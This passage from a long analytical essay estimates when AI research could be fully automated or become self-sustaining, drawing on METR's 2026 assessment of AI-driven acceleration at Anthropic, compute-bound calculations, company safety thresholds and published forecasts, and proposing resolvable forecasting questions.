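where T is training compute and min(A, T) is the smaller of the two. If T is 100 and A is 10, capability is 1,000. Automated researchers can raise A to 100 and capability to 10,000. If they then raise A to 1,000, nothing changes, because the laboratory's training runs are too small to use the better algorithms. Doubling T to 200 at that point would quadruple capability to 40,000.

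With T fixed, capability can't exceed T². Reaching a capability of a million would take a T of at least 1,000, ten times what this laboratory has, however clever its AI researchers are. In this calculation, the compute bound stops falling once the training runs are too small to benefit from better algorithms, whereas in the usual one every gain in algorithmic efficiency lowers it. Even a laboratory that has automated all its research would then have to wait for more chips.

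Real algorithms are unlikely to follow such a strict rule. Gundlach and colleagues found gains that grow with scale, but this may be partly because researchers had little reason to look for other kinds while training runs kept growing. Automated researchers with a fixed number of chips would have a reason to look for methods that make better use of small runs, as academic labs do now.

A company could test whether the feedback loop sustains itself before it automates everything. It would cap the size of training runs for a group of agents and track, over several months, how much compute they need to reach a fixed level of capability. If their gains stopped under the cap and resumed when the company raised it, self-sustaining acceleration would need more training compute than full automation does. If the gains continued under the cap, the compute that is enough for full automation might also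 be enough for self-sustaining acceleration.

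## Checking the estimate against measurements inside the laboratories

The estimate rests mostly on public models, published papers and guesses about what companies spend. In 2026, METR compared some of it with a laboratory's own records. Its staff studied Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October and concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because its researchers were using AI. If METR is right, the bound on training compute is now falling faster than the historical rates suggest, though the self-improvement loop could still be too weak to sustain itself.

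### What METR found at Anthropic

METR measured progress with AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

METR's overall judgement is less precise and also draws on evidence it could not publish. METR thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but wouldn't be surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. A task is well specified if a program or a language model can grade the result. Before the assessment, METR would have been surprised by a large acceleration, because research has diminishing returns and depends on growing compute.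 Most of the staff on the project now accept that the rate has roughly doubled, though some disagreement remains.

Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of algorithmic efficiency and training compute, headcounts, agent spending figures, and about 15 interviews. The unreleased models, three of which finished training between July and October 2026, matter most for the result. Their scores make it hard to believe that Anthropic made one large step with Claude Mythos and otherwise kept its old pace. Someone who saw only the public models could still argue this, according to the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

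METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (Infobae, 2026) reports that METR attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI use, with low confidence. Other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, with some signs that fully autonomous contributions will soon matter more.

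Compute still contributed to the progress, because Anthropic's training runs kept growing, but their growth did not speed up. The finding about training compute also does not rule out other inputs that money can buy, such as experiments, staff and data written by experts. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic's revenue has been growing about tenfold a year, so the company could afford much more of all three. METR lists causes other than AI among the reasons it may have overestimated the acceleration.

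### How firm is the doubling?

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions protected confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR warns that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to rely on METR's judgement more than they should. METR does not accept payment for such assessments, although AI companies give it access to their models and free usage.

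Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that a full account would give competitors a roadmap. He said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks".

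The doubling would look smaller against a faster baseline, and METR acknowledges that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. An earlier study by Epoch AI found that capabilities accelerated on three of four measures when developers introduced reasoning models, with a one-off jump and then a trend two to three times as steep. The fourth measure showed no acceleration. The first reasoning models appeared in late 2024, when AI was doing little of the research, so a new training method can produce a benchmark acceleration of this size without any feedback loop. METR's baseline also begins before reasoning models appeared, and the slower months at the start lower its average.

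A forecaster also needs to know how much of the recent gain was a single jump, because a jump, unlike a steeper slope, doesn't add to next year's progress. A reader who re-plotted METR's data in *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) found that the data also fit a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. The forecasts are fairly similar with or without the jump. If the old rate was 15 index points a year, a factor of 1.63 with the jump gives about 25 points a year, and a factor of 1.9 without it gives about 29.

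METR's figure may also be too low. Some growth rates had risen again shortly before the assessment ended, and AECI has sometimes understated how much new models help with real work. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck in algorithms, data or compute that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. However, its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as more detailed data arrived, and it isn't confident in its current view.

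The restriction to well-specified tasks is the most serious limitation in estimating a compute bound. Full automation includes choosing problems, interpreting ambiguous results and abandoning projects, none of which a program can easily grade. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data released by OpenAI and Google, that AI does much worse at such work than benchmarks suggest. From June to October 2026, the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's models could complete 80 per cent of the time grew much more slowly than predicted by extrapolating METR's chart.

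Naam's data don't refute METR's finding, because they come from other companies and concern a different kind of task. Models can improve twice as fast on tasks with a clear goal while improving slowly on everything else. METR is also finding benchmarks less useful. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), says that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

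### What faster progress does to the bound

If models improve faster while training compute keeps growing at the same rate, something else must be improving faster. The earlier index formula can show by how much:

points gained a year = 6.5 × [ln(growth in training compute) + ln(growth in algorithmic efficiency)]

According to dprkay, Anthropic's recent trend is 29 points a year. Dividing that by 1.9 gives a trend of about 15 points a year before October 2025. The growth of Anthropic's training compute is secret, but if it tripled every year throughout, it added about 7 points a year. Other improvements then added 8 points a year before October 2025 and 22 points a year since. The overall rate of progress roughly doubled, while the rate from sources other than training compute grew by a factor of 2.7.

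The next table converts those points into compute savings. The last column gives the time needed to gain 30 points if training runs stay the same size. In the earlier example, 30 points was the gap between the best current model and full automation.

| Pace compared with before October 2025 | Points a year | Yearly efficiency gain if training compute triples | Yearly efficiency gain if it grows fivefold | Years to gain 30 points with constant compute |
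|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 3.5× | 2× | 3.7 |
| 1.3 | 20 | 7× | 4× | 2.4 |
| 1.9 | 29 | 29× | 17× | 1.4 |
| 3 | 46 | 380× | 230× | 0.8 |

The last column is based on the assumption that training compute had been tripling. All the figures are calculated from METR's ratios and are not measurements of efficiency. They also depend on the assumption that a point on Anthropic's index equals a point on Epoch AI's, which may be wrong.

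At the old pace, the efficiency gain is close to Ho and colleagues' estimate of about 3. The 29-fold gain is above their later best guess of 10 but within their range. A 380-fold gain in one year is hard to believe, so either progress has not tripled or the slope of 6.5 no longer describes how these models improve. As in the earlier estimates, these gains also include the effects of better data and longer thinking before each answer.

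The last column is safer to use. If the index measured the abilities that full automation requires, the doubling would shorten the wait for a 30-point gain from nearly four years to less than a year and a half, even if nobody built a larger cluster. Laboratories do build larger clusters, and with training compute still tripling every year, the doubling would shorten the wait from two years to one.

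The training bound can fall much more than the total compute a project needs. Suppose full automation takes 1 unit of compute for the training run and 9 units for research, close to the proportions at OpenAI in 2024. If AI researchers then find a method that cuts the training run to 0.1 units, but use the same 9 units to find it, the total falls only from 10 units to 9.1. It could even rise if the agents use a lot of inference compute. METR saw Anthropic's spending on agents over time, but the public can't tell how much that spending contributed to the company's faster progress.

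The higher rate already includes the help researchers get from AI, so a forecaster shouldn't multiply it by a separate uplift (how many times more productive people are with AI than without).

### Why Anthropic's own figures range from 1.5 to 52

Anthropic has published or collected several measures of how much AI speeds up its research. They differ widely because each measures something different.

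| Measure | Value | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| System card for Claude Opus 5.5 | at least 1.5× | Pace of progress |
| System card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7× | Pace of progress |
| METR's assessment | 1.9× | Pace of progress on AECI, including newer internal models |
| Code shipped per engineer | 8× | Quantity of code, compared with 2021 to 2025 |
| Informal staff polls | 12× | Staff members' own estimates of their productivity |
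| Training-code task | from 3× to 52× | How much faster successive Claude models make a piece of training code run |
| Research that Claude "leads" | from under 1% to 26% | Anthropic's AI research and development, February to August 2026 |

Companies describe a new model's abilities and risks in a document called a system card. METR's figure is higher than the one in the Haiku system card because it includes data from newer models that Anthropic hasn't released. The estimates therefore overlap, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

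The 52-fold speedup is impressive, but it applies to one narrow task with a clear measure of success. If running such code took a tenth of a project's time, making it 52 times faster would speed up the whole project by only 11 per cent.

The share of research that Claude leads comes closer to measuring full automation. It rose very quickly, from under 1 per cent to 26 per cent in six months, but "leads" is a generous label. Claude worked under human supervision, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who was leading. A project that Claude leads may still need a person to notice that the research question is a bad one.

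### From more code to more research

Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its engineers were shipping eight times as much code as they did from 2021 to 2025. In a note published by METR, Kwa (2026) argues that this implies coding agents alone give researchers an uplift of more than 2x. Others at METR disagree, and Kwa adds that Claude checked the mathematics but no other person did.

A standard economic model shows how eight times the code could double research output. Suppose that

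research output = code^s × other work^(1 − s)

where s is the share of a researcher's effort that goes into coding. If s is a third and the other work stays the same, eight times the code doubles research output, because 8^(1/3) = 2. If s is a quarter, output rises by a factor of 1.7, and if it is a half, by 2.8.

The main weakness is the assumption that a line of code is worth as much now as it was before agents wrote code. If agents need twice as many lines for the same function, engineers are producing only four times as much useful code, and with s at a third, the uplift falls to 1.6. Engineers may also be writing more code for tools and experiments that weren't worth the effort before. That code is useful but probably contributes less to research on average.

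The staff polls are even weaker evidence. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, people using Anthropic's best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR considers this very weak evidence, because people answered quickly in informal Slack polls and a rise in employees' productivity doesn't speed up the company by the same factor.

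Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* examines an earlier claim of a fourfold gain by spelling out what it would mean. Taken literally, the claim means that Anthropic would be equally happy with its current staff and AI, or with staff who had no AI but did four hours of work in every hour, including meetings and thinking. The essay argues that this is very unlikely. A literal 12-fold gain is even harder to reconcile with a twofold rise in the company's pace.

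METR has good reason to distrust such reports. In its 2025 trial, 16 experienced programmers completed 246 tasks and could use AI on a random selection of them. They thought AI had reduced the time they took by 20 per cent, but it had increased it by 19 per cent, according to the abstract quoted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. They used models from early 2025, so we can infer little from the result about today's models. But it shows that experienced programmers can be wrong even about whether AI makes them faster or slower.

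The follow-up trial had a different problem, selection bias. Programmers who rely heavily on AI have a reason to refuse work they might have to do without it, so this kind of trial gets harder to run as AI becomes more useful. Among newly recruited programmers, METR (2026) estimated that AI shortened tasks by 4 per cent, with a confidence interval from 15 per cent shorter to 9 per cent longer. METR thinks the true gain could be much larger for the people and tasks that selection kept out of the trial.

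Self-reports may still be useful for following a trend. METR (2026) asked technical workers how much AI increased the value of their work at different dates, using the same wording for each. The median answer was 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and the median forecast for March 2027 was 2.5 times. Respondents also reported working three times as fast, but METR expects that figure to overstate the rise in value. If people exaggerate by a similar proportion each year, the growth in their answers is more informative than their level. But all three answers came from a single survey, so respondents had to remember 2025 and guess 2027.

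### When a company's own threshold is crossed

AI companies set thresholds for research automation in their safety policies, so that stronger safeguards apply before models become too dangerous. Anthropic's policy includes an early warning threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed this threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the report on biological anchors and now works at METR, said in a comment quoted by thezvi that Anthropic seemed to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

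METR (2026) criticised the argument in an earlier Anthropic report as weak because it overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before automating all of it. The report also relied on a staff survey that, according to METR, had too few respondents and poorly framed questions. METR later found something close to acceleration without full automation.

OpenAI's threshold is easier to compare with a measured rate of progress. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, a model counted as "Critical" for self-improvement if it could do the work of a superhuman researcher, or if it helped produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time needed in 2024 and sustained that pace for several months. A doubling of speed is well short of that fivefold increase. The lower "High" category required only that a model help every researcher about as much as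 a capable mid-career engineer would. A model could plausibly do that while people still choose all the research questions.

Crossing one of these thresholds therefore doesn't show that a laboratory has reached the compute bound for full automation. In September 2026, OpenAI wrote that "fully autonomous RSI is not happening today", as quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*. METR's findings at Anthropic are consistent with that statement.

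Outsiders haven't published a comparable assessment of the pace of research at OpenAI. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announces that the company began working with METR and three other groups in November. These groups will evaluate alignment, safeguards and monitoring, so they may not produce a figure for research speed to compare with Anthropic's.

### What AI finds on its own

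The best evidence on whether AI can do research without help comes from experiments in which people set the goal and then leave the system to work.

AI systems do well when a computer can score each attempt. In AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, language models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores them, and the best versions become the starting point for the next round. The system made an important piece of Gemini's training code 23 per cent faster, which shortened Gemini's training by about 1 per cent. Using that saving to extend the training run would add less than a tenth of a point to the model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The improvement fed back into the model family that had found it, but one improvement of this size is far too small to make AI progress accelerate. A laboratory would need hundreds a year, and the easiest ones would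 run out.

In METR's experiment with NanoGPT training, the agents' gains levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. NanoGPT training has a clear score and quick feedback, so agents should find most open-ended research harder. However, the limit applies to agents working alone with the models of that time, and a person who redirects them when they get stuck might get much more from the same spending.

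The experiment that Salvaggio cites, which Kirgis and colleagues published in July 2026, tested agents on open-ended research. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and worked on the questions behind two unpublished papers. The researchers who wrote those papers rejected both results. A repeat of one case with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar result, which suggests that the weakness was not specific to Anthropic's model. Two papers are a small sample, and researchers may grade a rival answer to their own question harshly. Anthropic has also trained several better models since then.

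These experiments fit what Anthropic's staff told METR. AI can make researchers faster by doing much of the programming and some of the searching, but people still have to decide what to try and recognise poor results. If AI's judgement on these matters improves with scale, the high rates of progress at Anthropic would bring full automation closer. But benchmark scores could keep rising twice as fast without lowering the bound for full automation by much if that judgement needs a different kind of training.

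### Putting the new figures into the acceleration condition

The earlier calibration relied on a survey of Anthropic's staff. The calculation below instead uses METR's assessment to start from the company's actual pace. It also relies on assumed inputs, and METR has not made this calculation.

1. Assume again that training compute triples every year and accounts for 7 of the 29 points gained. The other 22 points come from research, compared with 8 a year before October 2025.
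2. Attribute 80 per cent of the extra 14 points, or 11, to AI. Without AI, research would have added about 11 points a year, so AI doubled its pace.
3. Assume that doubling the pace took twice as much research effort. Spread over the 29 points that Anthropic gained in the year, this is a rise of 2^(1/29), or 2.4 per cent for each point.
4. Compare this with the 15 per cent a point that self-sustaining acceleration requires. The product of the three elasticities comes to about 0.16.

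On these numbers, the loop has about a sixth of the strength it needs. Changing the overall acceleration to 1.3 or 3 hardly affects the result. A larger acceleration means AI helped research more, but also that models gained more points, so the effect per point stays small. If training compute grew fivefold a year, the product would be 0.2. If researchers duplicate one another's work so much that doubling the pace takes four times the effort, it would be 0.31.

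| Evidence used | Rise in research effort per index point | Product |
|---|---|---|
| METR's estimate of the pace, with 80% of the acceleration due to AI | 2.4% | 0.16 |
| Fourfold gain in the staff survey of April 2026 | 9% | 0.56 |
| Staff polls: reported productivity doubles over about 10 points | 7% | 0.45 |
| Needed for self-sustaining acceleration | 15% | 1 |

The row for the staff polls uses an assumed gap of about four months, or 10 points, between Mythos 5 and the newer internal model. Even if one takes the 12-fold figure at face value, the reported gains grew too slowly between the two models to meet the condition.

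A product of 0.16 implies that progress would slow down if Anthropic's chips, revenue and other inputs stopped growing. But the calculation holds the return to research at 1, and a higher return would strengthen the loop proportionally. With the values from METR's estimate, the loop would sustain itself only if the return were more than 6.

The calculation also averages over a whole year, so it could miss a recent change. AI's help may have grown mostly in the last few months, as the signs of more autonomous work suggest. To meet the condition, research effort would have to double within about 4.5 index points, which Anthropic now gains in eight weeks. METR's published ratios are too coarse to reveal such a change. Anthropic could look for it by estimating how much each new internal model speeds up research compared with the previous one.

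## Turning the estimate into forecasts and resolvable questions

METR's assessment shows how fast one laboratory is progressing, but forecasting full automation also requires an estimate of the gap in effective compute between today's best model and the training bound. Nobody knows this gap well, so the calculation below starts with single values and then replaces them with ranges.

### A worked forecast

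Suppose, as before, that full automation needs 100 times the effective compute of the best model of October 2026. If training compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, effective compute grows 15-fold a year. The gap then closes in

ln(gap) / ln(yearly growth) = ln(100) / ln(15) = 1.7 years

or by the middle of 2028. If training runs stop growing, only efficiency improves, and the wait is ln(100) / ln(3) = 4.2 years, until the end of 2030.

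An architecture that gave a one-off tenfold gain on top of the usual trend would bring the date forward by about 10 months if training compute were still growing, and by 2.1 years if it were frozen. It would save more time with frozen compute because ordinary progress would take longer to match the gain.

These dates cover only the training run. Experiments may need several times as much compute as the training run, but laboratories already use compute in roughly that proportion. If their compute for experiments grows as fast as their compute for training runs, the dates stay the same.

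The 4.2 years for frozen compute depends on the strong assumption that efficiency keeps tripling every year. If experimental compute is frozen too, something else has to keep research going. In Jones's model with β at 1 and constant research effort, efficiency rises by a fixed amount each year instead of a fixed percentage. Starting from today's rate, a hundredfold gain would take about 90 years. Whether the wait is closer to 4 years or to 90 depends on how far AI labour can make up for the lack of compute growth.

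The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Years to close the gap |
|---|---|
| None (100-fold gap, compute 5× a year, efficiency 3× a year) | 1.7 |
| Gap of 10 | 0.9 |
| Gap of 10,000 | 3.4 |
| Training compute grows 2× a year | 2.6 |
| Efficiency grows 2× a year | 2.0 |
| Efficiency grows 10× a year | 1.2 |

The size of the effective compute gap affects the forecast date more than any other assumption except a complete freeze on training compute. Raising the gap from 10-fold to 10,000-fold delays the date by two and a half years, while varying the efficiency rate across its range shifts it by only ten months. The reworked version of Davidson's model put full automation at 200,000 times the effective compute of late-2024 systems, which implies a date of mid-2029 at the same 15-fold annual growth.

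*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) finds instead that long-range forecasts of task length depend much more on the doubling rate than on constant factors. Its example starts with OpenAI's o1, which succeeded at 39-minute tasks 50% of the time, and a doubling time of 218 days. One-month tasks are about eight doublings, or 4.8 years, away. If o1's true figure were half as long, the date would slip by 218 days, but halving the doubling time would bring it forward by 2.4 years. A twofold error in the compute gap also has little effect, shifting the worked forecast by about three months. The gap matters most in this forecast only because it is uncertain by a factor of a thousand.

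To get a probability, a forecaster can treat the gap as lognormally distributed, with a median of 100 and about a two-in-three chance of lying between 10 and 1,000. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, it will have grown 225-fold by October 2028, and the chance that the gap is smaller than that is 64 per cent. Allowing for uncertainty about growth, with a typical range of 8-fold to 27-fold a year, lowers the chance only to 62 per cent. Raising the median gap to 1,000, with growth kept at 15-fold a year, lowers it to 26 per cent.

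The calculation also assumes that scaling up today's methods would eventually lead to full automation. If the forecaster gives this assumption a 70 per cent chance of being true, because research judgement may need a new idea, the 64 per cent probability falls to 45 per cent. Even by October 2030, when the gap would almost certainly have closed, the probability of full automation by this route couldn't exceed 70 per cent.

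### If compute grows more slowly

If the largest training run kept growing fivefold a year, it would be 625 times larger in four years than it is today. Data centre capacity is unlikely to grow nearly that fast. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expects the world's largest data centres to have a combined capacity of 92 gigawatts by the end of 2030, 2.6 times the 2024 level. Training runs can grow faster than capacity because chips will do more work per watt and a laboratory can take a larger share of the total, but it can't keep increasing its share for long.

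Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated how much a slowdown would delay progress. They assume that the length of the tasks a model can complete depends on its effective compute, and that algorithmic progress depends only on experimental compute. Task lengths and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, so their model implies

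future growth in task length = past growth in task length × (future compute growth / past compute growth)

where growth means the yearly rate on a logarithmic scale. If compute growth halves, so does growth in task length.

Whitfill and colleagues tested part of this on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, in which models of different sizes share the same algorithms. Within a family, models with ten times the compute could complete tasks about 2.8 times as long. The relationship was close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale, with some levelling off among the largest models. They don't consider evidence from two families decisive.

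The forecast bases future compute on OpenAI's spending projections, reported in the press in September 2025, in which growth slows from about 2028. On that path, models can complete one-month tasks half the time in 2033 instead of 2029, and they reach 80 per cent reliability on those tasks seven years later than the trend suggests. If the levelling off is real, the delays are longer, and even 50 per cent reliability on one-week tasks is delayed by seven years instead of two.

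A slowdown delays harder milestones more because more of the remaining progress falls in the slow years. In the worked forecast, if training compute grows fivefold a year for two years and 1.5-fold a year after that, a 100-fold gap closes before the slowdown starts, while a 10,000-fold gap takes 4.5 years instead of 3.4.

The model can't serve as evidence against an intelligence explosion, because it has no term for AI researchers and assumes that software alone can't cause acceleration. Adding human researchers hardly changes the result, since halving compute growth then cuts growth in task length by 45 per cent instead of 50.

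Anthropic's progress has sped up without faster growth in training compute. This seems to contradict the model, but Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, considers experimental compute a likely cause. If he is right, progress would slow again once laboratories could no longer expand their experiments so quickly.

*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, gives another reason to expect a slowdown. Task lengths had been growing about tenfold a year, up from roughly threefold before 2024. The post suggests that companies gained the extra speed by scaling up reinforcement learning from a small share of training compute, and that they can't keep doing so once that share is large. It predicted that the slower pace would return in 2026 or 2027. METR's data from Anthropic show no slowdown by October 2026. The post also notes that compute did not grow any faster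 during the speedup, so progress may depend less on compute than Whitfill and colleagues assume.

### Writing a question that somebody can resolve

"Will RSI happen by 2030?" can be resolved only if the question specifies which form of RSI counts, how to measure it, what baseline period to use, who judges the outcome, and how to resolve the question if the data stay secret.

METR (2025) came close in a pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute. Participants gave the probability that effective compute would grow by at least as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. To compare an earlier model with a later one, METR imagined a team with only the earlier algorithms and about three months to adapt them to a bigger budget. The growth in effective compute is how many times more compute that team would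 need to match the later model.

If effective compute grew 15-fold a year in the baseline period, it would have to grow about 3,400-fold a year for two years to meet this definition. But the definition includes compute that a laboratory buys, so an enormous increase in spending could satisfy it without any self-improvement. METR therefore also asked about separate components. The participants thought physical compute was unlikely to accelerate sharply and that post-training was the most likely source of rapid gains. A hypothetical panel of experts would judge the outcome by comparing the economic value of the models, so somebody would have to convene a real panel before the question could be resolved.

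Anthropic's threshold for "dramatic acceleration" has a better baseline, the fastest sustained rate of progress before AI contributed much to research. As Cotra (2026) summarises it in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic has to observe or expect progress twice as fast as that rate, and automation has to be a plausible cause, as opposed to faster growth in compute or other inputs. Using the fastest earlier rate prevents anyone from making progress look accelerated by comparing it with a slow period. METR's 1.9 is relative to an average that includes slow months, so it doesn't by itself show that Anthropic has met the first condition.

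The threshold is less clear about who decides whether it has been met. In early November 2026, Anthropic wrote in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, while Cotra thought it already had. Even a forecaster who had predicted the pace of research perfectly could not have known how a question based on this threshold would resolve.

Secrecy is the hardest part of writing resolvable questions. METR could publish its main conclusions but not most of the evidence behind them, so a question that requires outsiders to check the data might never resolve. Sam McCandlish's promised report is meant to include Anthropic's position relative to its own threshold, according to his statement in ETV Bharat. That would help, although the company would be judging itself. OpenAI has published the perplexity of its base models over time and suggested it as a measure of progress, as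 Zvi reports in *AI #197*. A series like that is easy to update, but it doesn't measure what post-training adds.

The vague question about 2030 can become two good ones.

| | Full automation | Self-sustaining acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Before 2030, AI systems at one company do all the research for a new model, from choosing experiments to running the final training. People may approve budgets and safety checks but may not propose, select or correct experiments. | Before 2030, a research group with fixed staff and chips keeps speeding up for 18 months. It starts with one AI model and may then use only successors that it trains itself. |
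| Measure | The new model scores at least 5 points more on the Epoch Capabilities Index than the company's previous best. | The compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability. On a logarithmic scale, the saving in each six-month period is at least 20 per cent larger than in the one before. |
| Baseline | The company's best model, released or not, on the day the project starts | The first six months |
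| Judge | A majority of three outside assessors, chosen in advance, who can read the project's records | The same assessors, with access to the group's training runs |
| If the data stay secret | The question is void. A companion question covers whether any company will open its records. | The question is void. A companion question covers whether any company will run and disclose such a test. |

In the second question, a group that first doubled its efficiency in six months would need a 2.3-fold gain in the next six and a 2.7-fold gain in the last six. The limit on outside models matters because a group could otherwise import progress by switching to a better model from another laboratory. The first question sets no limit on time or cost, so a slow and expensive automated project would count.

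Voiding questions can bias the record. If companies become more secretive when progress is fast, the questions that resolve will come mostly from periods of slow progress. The companion questions make this bias visible. Counting silence as a "no" would be worse, because it would mix up the chance of the event with the chance of disclosure.

Conditional questions have a different weakness. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* points out that they measure correlation, when policymakers usually want to know about causes. For example, forecasters might think full automation is more likely if governments cap training runs, but only because they expect governments to impose a cap after seeing alarming progress.

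Precise wording also lets anyone put the question to AI forecasters. According to Astral Codex Ten, these systems now match or beat the best human forecasters on traditional questions. They did much worse on conditional questions in a test about a year earlier, and success on elections or economic data is weak evidence that they can forecast a process with no precedent.

### What the published forecasts are about

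Published dates for RSI and related events run from 2027 to 2050, but much of the spread comes from differences between the events. The AI Futures Project forecasts three of them. The automated coder, introduced earlier, replaces software engineers. The superhuman AI researcher is good enough that a company would choose it over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Top-expert-dominating AI beats top experts at virtually every cognitive task. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) forecasts the automated coder, and *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts the other two.

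The Decoder reported in May 2026 that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave probabilities for an AI that builds its successor with no human involvement, which is close to full automation. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that outperforms a very good professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Metaculus, a forecasting site, has separate questions on "weakly general" AI and the first general AI system.

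| Forecast | Made in | Event | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's pilot | August 2025 | Threefold acceleration of effective compute for two years, before 2029 | Experts 20%, superforecasters 8% |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues | April 2026 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo's median: mid-2028 |
| Jack Clark | May 2026 | AI builds its successor without people | About 30% by 2027, 60% by the end of 2028 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | June 2026 | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | Median 2050 for experts, 2047 for superforecasters |
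| Metaculus | July 2026 | Weakly general AI; first general AI system | August 2028; October 2032 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher; top-expert-dominating AI | Likely in 2027; 35–65% before 2028 |

Clark's 60 per cent and the 20 per cent from METR's experts are compatible, because AI could build its successors without tripling the pace of progress. When participants in METR's pilot assumed that AI had already outperformed people on month-long, open-ended research projects, their median probability of a tripling was still only 20.5 per cent among experts and 18 per cent among superforecasters. Under the stronger assumption that a panel had agreed AI could replace human researchers, the experts considered a tripling more likely than not, while some superforecasters remained much more sceptical. The pilot had only eight experts and ten superforecasters, so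 one or two different participants could have moved the medians noticeably.

The 2050 median conflicts with AI Futures' forecast for top-expert-dominating AI, a similarly broad event. But it doesn't imply that AI research will be automated late, because that needs a much narrower set of skills. The experts may also be too cautious. The Forecasting Research Institute itself finds that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

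### Revisions since November 2026

Before METR's assessment of Anthropic, Eli Lifland of AI Futures expected a superhuman AI researcher in about 2030. Afterwards, he moved his median to 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, had put the chance of one before 2029 at 50 per cent. The group estimates that AI now speeds up Anthropic's progress by a factor of 1.7. In the group's August model, the chance of that speedup by November was less than 4 per cent, even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive in the group.

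Lifland and colleagues then forecast the date in several ways. They get July or September 2027 by extending the recent improvement in "research taste" (the ability to choose good experiments), late 2027 by extending the share of research that Anthropic has automated, and mid-2028 by extending staff members' estimates of their own productivity. Their earliest median, February 2027, comes from running the August model many times and keeping only the runs in which AI has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7 by November.

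That last method treats an uncertain measurement as a fact. METR wouldn't be surprised by a total acceleration of 1.3, and a forecaster whose model gave 1.7 less than a 4 per cent chance should suspect the true figure is lower. Keeping only the matching runs also means relying on the most extreme versions of a model that has just failed. The other methods avoid this problem, but they all extend trends from a single company, so they aren't independent.

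The group's earlier revisions also suggest caution. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) reports that improvements to the model had moved its median for full coding automation by three to five years, more than new evidence had. In April 2026, part of the move to earlier dates came from Kokotajlo's judgement that an automated coder would need to handle one-year tasks, rather than three-year tasks, at 80 per cent reliability. By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, had added revenue and coding uplift as ways to set the required effective compute, because nobody knows which task length corresponds to an automated coder. The new dates may still be right, but they can move by years when the forecasters change how they calculate them.

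In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had reached about 65 per cent of the pace in their own scenario, *AI 2027*. They later raised that estimate to about 75 per cent. In November they judged that AI was speeding up research five months ahead of the scenario. A forecast can overestimate progress on benchmarks and underestimate research acceleration, so one overall grade for a scenario isn't very informative.

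Cotra gives the clearest argument for taking a doubling so seriously. She estimates that software is improving two to three times as fast as before, close to the factor of 2.7 calculated earlier. If labour and experimental compute matter equally, labour has to rise by the square of that speedup, or 4 to 9 times. Because ideas also get harder to find, she guesses that AI now multiplies researchers' labour by about ten. She writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

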